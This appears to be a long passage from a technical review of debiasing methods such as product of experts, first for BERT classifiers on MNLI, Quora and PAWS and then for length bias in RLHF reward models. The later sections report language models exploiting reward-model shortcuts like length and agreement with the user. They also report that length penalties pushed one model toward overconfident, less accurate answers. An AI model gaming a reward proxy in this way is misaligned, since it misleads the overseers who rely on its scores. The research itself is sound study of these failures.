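The loss is larger when the shortcut works on more of the training data. In the Quora data, for example, shared words are a strong cue that two questions are duplicates. In PAWS, the matching out-of-distribution test set, the questions in each pair share most of their words, but most pairs are not duplicates. The table gives BERT's accuracy for each label, as reported in *Mind the Trade-off*.

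| Training method | Quora, duplicates | Quora, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |

Product-of-experts training raises BERT's accuracy on the PAWS non-duplicates by 40 points but lowers it on the duplicates by 26. After plain training, BERT answers "duplicate" on 97% of the duplicates and 90% of the non-duplicates, a gap of 7 points. After product-of-experts training, it does so on 71% and 50%, a gap of 21 points. The model now tells the two apart better, but it also answers "duplicate" much less often, as happened with "entailment" on HANS. This shift also lowers its accuracy on Quora's own duplicates by nearly 8 points.

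Word-overlap features alone solve almost 80% of the Quora training examples. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of all Quora examples, compared with 12% on MNLI. On such an example, a main model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 receives a gradient below 0.2, compared with 0.5 under plain training. More than half of the Quora examples therefore contribute little to training while the main model's predictions are still near 0.5.

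*Mind the Trade-off* proposes confidence regularization as a remedy. This method keeps every example but trains the main model to predict less confidently where the shortcut gives the right answer. It preserved in-distribution accuracy on MNLI and FEVER but not on Quora.

### Probing for the shortcut

Accuracy depends only on a model's answers, so it doesn't show what information the model has available. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested for this information with a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input from a trained model's internal vectors. They froze each BERT after training, then trained a linear probe on the vector that BERT passes to its final classification layer to predict whether the input contained a shortcut.

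They probed for three shortcuts:

- Overlap: every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
- Negation: the hypothesis or claim contains one of 27 negative words, such as "no", "never" or "didn't".

Half of the examples in each probing dataset contained the shortcut, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Because a shortcut predicts the label, a probe's success might partly come from information in the vector about the model's answer. To check this, Mendelson and Belinkov probed examples with the same label and found the same trends.

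A probe's accuracy alone can mislead, since a probe may need many examples to reach it. They therefore also measured description length, using a method that Voita and Titov introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine sending the probe's yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the vectors. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With a probe, the sender transmits the first 2% of the labels at that price, and both sides train the same probe on them. They use it to encode the next portion, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. A label to which the current probe gives probability m costs −log₂ m bits, so a label predicted with 90% confidence costs only 0.15 bits. The total is the description length, and

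compression = bits needed without a probe / description length.

Compression is high if the probe predicts the labels well after seeing only a few of them. In the MNLI overlap dataset, the 18,542 training labels take 18,542 bits to encode without a probe. Plain BERT's compression of 3.2 reduces this to about 5,800 bits.

Mendelson and Belinkov debiased models with product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularization. They combined these methods with models of a known shortcut and with weak learners, sometimes frozen and sometimes trained jointly, and trained each combination five times. The table gives compression for two versions of product of experts, one trained jointly with a model of the known shortcut and one trained against a frozen weak learner. The last column gives the correlation, across six to eight debiased models, between compression and improvement on the matching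 out-of-distribution test.

| Dataset and shortcut | Pretrained BERT | Plain training | Product, known shortcut | Product, weak learner | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, overlap | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| MNLI, subsequence | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.63 |
| MNLI, negation | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −0.26 |
| SNLI, overlap | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| SNLI, subsequence | 2.2 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.67 |
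| SNLI, negation | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.76 |
| FEVER, negation | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.29 |

Plain training on the task already makes the shortcuts much easier to extract than they are from pretrained BERT. Product-of-experts training usually makes them even easier to extract. This further effect is clearest for negation on SNLI and for the two word-overlap shortcuts on MNLI. On FEVER, and for word overlap on SNLI, it is only about as large as the variation between runs.

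Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that the more successfully a method debiases a model's predictions, the more accessible it makes the shortcut. The seven correlations support this only weakly, because with so few models none reaches the usual 5% significance level. In a second test, they strengthened a single method, debiased focal loss, by raising its exponent from 1 to 4, and overlap and subsequence became easier to extract from models trained on MNLI.

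There are exceptions in both directions. On SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression for overlap and subsequence than plain BERT but did better out of distribution. On MNLI, some debiased models encoded negation more accessibly but didn't improve on the hard set.

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) later found the same pattern on MNLI. With the product of experts, compression rose from 3.3 to 3.7 for overlap and from 3.2 to 3.8 for subsequence, but barely changed for negation. The paper's own method trains the model to give similar vectors to examples that share a label but differ in their shortcuts, and different vectors to examples that share a shortcut but differ in their labels. This lowered compression for all three shortcuts, to 2.8 for overlap, 2.8 for subsequence and 1.9 for negation. It also improved out-of-distribution accuracy,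 so a model can become more robust without its shortcuts becoming more accessible.

### Why the shortcut becomes easier to extract

One possible explanation is that debiased models encode more linguistic information of every kind, including the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this on nine other properties, such as the tense of the main verb and whether its subject is singular or plural. Average compression was slightly higher in the debiased models than in plain BERT for all nine, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs. For tense, compression rose from 2.4 to 2.5. A general improvement of this size cannot explain the larger increases for the shortcuts.

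Another explanation is that a model must detect a shortcut to offset it. For instance, a main model trained against an overconfident bias-only model learns to contradict the shortcut. Lyu and colleagues offer a similar account, in which these methods change how the label depends on the shortcut without removing the shortcut from the model's vectors.

This explains why the shortcut remains but not why it becomes more accessible than after plain training, since a plainly trained model also has to detect it. Perhaps plain BERT can treat overlap as one more sign of entailment, while a debiased BERT has to keep overlap separate from the other signs to discount it. A linear probe would then find overlap more easily in the debiased model.

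Neither study tested this explanation directly, but one could do so by calibrating the bias-only model before training the main model. If the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label, the main model has nothing to offset when the bias-only model is accurate, so the shortcut should become harder to extract.

The extra information isn't necessarily harmful. As Mendelson and Belinkov point out, their probe detects only whether a negative word is present, and a model needs that information to understand the sentence. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information in its predictions, which would require evidence from the model's behavior.

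### Different errors from the bias-only model

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared the losses of the main model and the bias-only model example by example. The losses correlate strongly when both models have high loss on the same examples. Product-of-experts training lowered this correlation compared with plain training. The method with the lower correlation also had the better accuracy: product-of-experts on MNLI and its hard set, and debiased focal loss on HANS. Sanh and colleagues also found a lower correlation with a weak learner, and adding the plain loss raised it again.

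These results show that the main model's behavior changes, but they follow partly from the training method, since the loss penalizes agreement with the bias-only model. A main model that had learned to contradict the shortcut would also have a low correlation. Better evidence comes from datasets that nobody designed around the shortcut.

### Transfer to other inference datasets

The SNLI-trained BERT of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten other inference datasets, but eight of the gains were below one point. Tuning the strength of the bias-only model separately for each dataset could alone produce some gains of that size. On the two MNLI sets, which share SNLI's shortcuts, accuracy fell by 0.8 and 0.5 points.

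Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with InferSent, and Sanh and colleagues ran a similar one with BERT and a weak learner. The table shows the change in accuracy from plain to product-of-experts training on the six datasets used in all three experiments.

| Test set | BERT, hypothesis-only model | BERT, weak learner | InferSent, hypothesis-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail (science questions) | +3.8 | +4.4 | −1.1 |
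| SPR (semantic roles) | +2.6 | +4.6 | +9.2 |
| AddOneRTE (added adjectives) | +0.5 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| DPR (pronouns) | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | +0.6 | −6.1 | +0.4 |

SPR is the only dataset on which scores improve clearly in all three experiments. Scores on SciTail improve by about four points in both experiments with BERT, but not with InferSent. On DPR, every model scores close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the small gains there mean little.

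The gains on SPR and SciTail are the best evidence here that the product can improve a model beyond the tests designed for its shortcut. But even these gains might partly reflect a change in how often the model gives each answer. SciTail has only two labels, entailment and neutral, and neither study reports accuracy for each label.

### Moving to another shortcut

A main model that stops using one shortcut may start relying on another. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested this on six artificial tasks with two planted shortcuts each. Three tasks compare sequences of ten numbers, and three compare sentences. The bias-only model covers only the first shortcut, a give-away number or word. The second, hidden shortcut is a match between the two inputs, such as the same last number in both sequences. The two shortcuts are independent of each other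 and of the true rule.

The table shows how often BERT's answers agreed with the label that a shortcut indicated, first with plain training and then with the product of experts. A model that ignores the shortcut agrees 50% of the time. The last column gives accuracy on test data without either shortcut.

| Task | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
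| Compare the first numbers | 99 → 50 | 53 → 60 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 98 → 50 | 61 → 63 | 83.0 → 80.8 |
| Check sums for divisibility | 98 → 50 | 69 → 99 | 49.9 → 50.0 |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90 → 50 | 75 → 100 | 67.6 → 70.1 |
| Resolve "and" and "or" | 85 → 50 | 64 → 75 | 100.0 → 93.8 |
| Resolve pronouns | 92 → 48 | 73 → 100 | 50.2 → 50.6 |

In every task, product-of-experts training almost eliminated BERT's reliance on the targeted shortcut, but its reliance on the hidden one rose. The increase was largest where BERT had trouble learning the true rule. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, BERT followed the hidden shortcut nearly every time and did no better than guessing on data without shortcuts.

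In theory, product-of-experts training should make the main model rely more on hidden shortcuts, meaning those the bias-only model doesn't cover. The product discounts only what the bias-only model covers, so a hidden shortcut counts as part of the legitimate input. Under plain training, the targeted shortcut already solves many examples, so learning the hidden one would reduce the loss only a little. Once the product discounts the targeted shortcut, the hidden one becomes the next easiest way to reduce the loss.

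Weighting the examples had the same effect and was sometimes worse. On the sums task, it raised agreement with the hidden shortcut to 90%, compared with 63% for product of experts. Ravichander and colleagues also found that noisier labels made models trained with either method rely more on the hidden shortcut. They reached the same conclusions with DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model than BERT.

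The size of the effect in real datasets is unknown because they contain many overlapping shortcuts. In experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, training on MNLI against a hypothesis-only model slightly lowered accuracy on HANS, which is at most weak evidence of a shift towards relying on word overlap.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test product-of-experts training for such a shift, but work on related methods raises the same concern. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods for reducing social stereotypes to ten language models. Reducing one kind of stereotype, such as those about gender, often made others worse or made the model less coherent. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which introduces another method against shortcuts, lists overreliance on the remaining shortcuts as a key limitation. It argues that this happens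 mainly when researchers fail to identify all the shortcuts.

Even identifying every shortcut may not be enough. Ravichander and colleagues repeated their experiment on data whose only shortcut was the targeted one. Product-of-experts training again removed it, but accuracy on data without shortcuts improved clearly only on the easiest number task, from 86.7% to 95.2%. Accuracy stayed close to chance on the divisibility and pronoun tasks, and fell from 85.3% to 69.8% on the sums task.

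## The same method in reward models for language models

A reward model scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and train the reward model to predict which one they prefer. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

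The best-known shortcut in reward models is length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs in rm-static, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. Their reward model, trained in the standard way, picked the preferred answer in 81% of pairs where that was the longer one, but in only 57% of the others. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more directly, on models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The scores rose when a language model padded the steps without changing their meaning.

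Few studies have tried a product of experts against this shortcut. The main evidence comes from the original 2023 paper and two retests by groups proposing their own methods.

### The pairwise form of the loss

A comparison is a classification with two labels, "first answer better" and "second answer better". Let Δr be the main model's score for the answer people chose minus its score for the one they rejected, and let Δs be the same difference for the bias-only model. Multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalizing gives

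q = σ(Δr) σ(Δs) / [σ(Δr) σ(Δs) + σ(−Δr) σ(−Δs)] = σ(Δr + Δs).

The main model's and bias-only model's score differences between the chosen and rejected answers are added, and the sigmoid of the sum is q, the combined probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The loss is −log q. Its gradient is −(1 − q) with respect to the main model's score for the chosen answer and 1 − q with respect to its score for the rejected one. The class prior needs no correction because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. After training, only the main model supplies rewards.

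Suppose the main model slightly favors the chosen answer, with Δr = 0.5, and the bias-only model favors the longer answer by 2 points.

| Training and pair | Δr + Δs | Probability of the human choice | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, either pair | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Product, people chose the longer answer | 2.5 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Product, people chose the shorter answer | −1.5 | 18% | 1.70 | 0.82 |

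The main model learns little from the first pair because length already explains the preference. From the second, it has to learn other features that favor the chosen response strongly enough to outweigh length.

On real data the correction may be much milder. A bias-only model whose only input is which answer is longer, calibrated on rm-static, would give the longer answer a 58% chance of being preferred. That corresponds to a score difference of 0.32, and the two gradients would be 0.31 and 0.46.

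In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the same sum inside the sigmoid. One network produces a quality score and a length score, and they discard the length score before reinforcement learning. Because the loss depends only on the sum, they add terms that encourage the length score to correlate with length and discourage the quality score from doing so.

### A small, noisy bias-only model

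Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the product of experts to length bias. Their main model has 7 billion parameters. Their bias-only model is a weak learner, a language model with 560 million parameters that reads the whole text instead of receiving its length as a number. To keep the small model from learning content, they add random noise to the vectors that represent its input words, which obscures the meaning but doesn't change the number of words. They also give it a higher learning rate, on the grounds that small models with high learning rates tend to learn simpler patterns.

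Both models train together on the combined loss. Shen and colleagues cite the joint training of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues as the basis for their own. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also train the bias-only model on a separate loss, but Shen and colleagues describe no such loss. Without it, each model could learn some of both length and content.

The reported accuracies suggest that the bias-only model probably learned useful content, as the bag-of-words classifier of He and colleagues did. In one experiment it predicted about 66.7% of human choices correctly, compared with 67.5% for the main model and 66.9% for a plainly trained one. Always choosing the longer answer would score only about 58% on rm-static, which comes from the same collection of comparisons. In a second table, which varies the model size, a bias-only model with 560 million parameters scores 56.4%, about what length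 alone would give, but the main model scores only 57.1%. The two tables are hard to reconcile, but in both the bias-only model is within one percentage point of the main model.

The exact loss is also uncertain because the printed formula takes logarithms of the raw rewards, which can be negative. The natural reading is a sum inside the sigmoid, but Shen and colleagues may have computed something else.

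### What Shen and colleagues found

They trained three language models on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" comparisons. The table gives the average answer length (the paper does not state the unit) and the correlation between reward and length.

| Language model | Length before reinforcement learning | Length after, plain reward | Length after, product | Correlation, plain reward | Correlation, product |
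|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The product of experts made the answers shorter for all three models, and did so again on rm-static. The correlation with length fell but did not disappear. That correlation is also a poor predictor of how reinforcement learning will change length, since Alpaca had the weakest correlation and by far the largest growth in length. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward whatever raises its score, so it can amplify a weak shortcut that would cause only a few errors in a classifier.

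For Alpaca, Shen and colleagues also compared the quality of the answers. Human judges preferred the product-trained model to the one trained with the plain reward in 57% of comparisons, the automatic evaluator AlpacaFarm in 61% and GPT-4 in 60%, with ties counted as half. Against the model before any reinforcement learning, the product-trained model won only 54%, 59% and 56%. Training with the plain reward had apparently made the language model slightly worse, and therefore easier to beat. Shen and colleagues give no margins of error and note that they used a limited number of samples in the human evaluation.

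The size of the rewards can also affect length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty for drifting from the starting model by that constant. If the bias-only model accounted for half of every score difference, the language model would stay closer to its starting point, and its answers would grow less for that reason alone. Shen and colleagues normalized the rewards, which should largely prevent this.

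### Two retests

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained two language models with several reward models and measured average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Zheng and colleagues used three language models to write solutions to mathematical problems, and reward models to pick the best of 16. The table includes each group's proposed method and a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount of reward per word or token.

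| Study and language model | Plain reward | Length penalty | Product | The group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 66.2 |
| Li and colleagues: OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 56.5 | 57.9 | 59.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues: Llama 3 70B | 57.9 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 61.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues: MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 48.2 | 48.4 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues: Muggle-Math 13B | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 45.9 |

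The product changed accuracy by at most two points, raising it in two cases and lowering it in three. It shortened the chosen solutions for all three models of Zheng and colleagues, by 9% to 16%. It beat the length penalty in three of the five cases. Both groups had an interest in their own method doing better. Li and colleagues also describe Shen and colleagues' method as one network with an extra output for length, which is closer to *ODIN*, so they may have tested something different from the original.

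A further difficulty is that the preferred answers in their training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet the plain reward model's scores still rose with length (correlation 0.53). A bias-only model that reads only the length would probably learn from such data that shorter answers are preferred. Training with the product would then push the main model towards longer answers.

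Zheng and colleagues' own method also fits a bias model to noisy input. They train this model to correlate with length and then, when scoring, subtract both a length penalty and a term based on the bias model's output.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to a pure bias-only model for length. They train a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The fitted curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattens or falls slightly, so a penalty proportional to length would not match it. They then train the reward model to be uncorrelated with this curve, rather than multiplying the two models. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 57% to 66% where people preferred the shorter answer and lowered it from 81% to 74% where they preferred the longer one. None of these studies tests the simplest version of the product, which uses a frozen model whose only input is length.

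### When length is a sign of quality

The product's independence assumption is implausible for length, because an answer that explains more usually needs more words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that removing the effect of length can make a reward model less accurate. On comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, a plain reward model was right 62.2% of the time and *ODIN* 57.9%. *ODIN* had a lower error rate than the plain model on pairs where length is no guide to the human choice (39% against 64%), but a higher one on "length-sensitive" pairs (45% against 19%), apparently those in which people preferred the longer answer.

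Their remedy is to compute separate quality and length scores and put the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score.

This resembles the gate in learned-mixin, except that Bu and colleagues keep both the weight and the length score in the final reward. Accuracy rose to 63.2%. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4o preferred the resulting language model to the plainly trained one in 37% of comparisons and preferred the plainly trained one in 28%. For *ODIN*, the figures were 28% and 31%. But Lamparth and colleagues note that this comparison did not match answers by length, whereas Chen and colleagues had found an advantage for *ODIN* among answers of the same length.

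A product with a length-only model would fall between these two approaches. Suppose half the prompts ask for explanations and half ask for facts, and people prefer the longer answer 75% of the time on the first half and 41% on the second. The average is 58%, which a model that sees only which answer is longer predicts for every prompt. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, the main model's optimal prediction is 68% for explanations and 33% for facts. This removes the average preference for length but keeps the difference between the two kinds of prompt. It also makes the main model undervalue longer explanations that people prefer.

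### Other shortcuts and other remedies

The pairwise product can also be applied to biases other than length. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40% of their training pairs, choosing the preferred answer 70% of the time and the rejected one otherwise. For these pairs, an accurate bias-only model would only need to add 0.85 to the score of the answer with the phrase, since σ(0.85) is 70%. They did not test the product on this bias because they regard it as a method for length. When they added the phrase to rejected answers in the test data, plain training reached 82.6% accuracy and their own method reached 88.6%.

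Real agreement with the user is harder to isolate than a fixed phrase. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to remove from trained reward models the internal direction that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing. The measure was how often a reward model switched from a right answer to a wrong one suggested by the user. This rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on one benchmark, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another on a set of mathematical questions.

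*Selective Tie Learning*, by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), changes the training data instead of the loss. It adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the shortcut, and labels each answer as preferred half the time. Training on a tie pushes the difference between the two answers' scores towards zero. This push is strongest when the model's scores currently differ a lot, so Moya and colleagues select those ties. They tested the method on language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With the shortcut reversed in the test data, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy on a hotel recommendation task and 68.4% on a task with planted emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 random ties. They did not test a product of experts. The method works without an estimate of how strong the shortcut is, but it needs a way to change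 the shortcut without changing the quality of the answer, which is easy for emojis but harder for length.

Correcting one shortcut can also lead a language model to use another, as Ravichander and colleagues found for classifiers. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with a length penalty. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test with only those questions would not have shown the harm.

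They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature. The outcome depends on which answers the language model learns to produce, so researchers have to train a language model with the corrected reward, or use that reward to select among its answers, and then measure other features such as confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 works they survey reports enough to establish that a correction succeeded. Shen and colleagues trained language models with the corrected reward but did not measure whether features other than length had changed.
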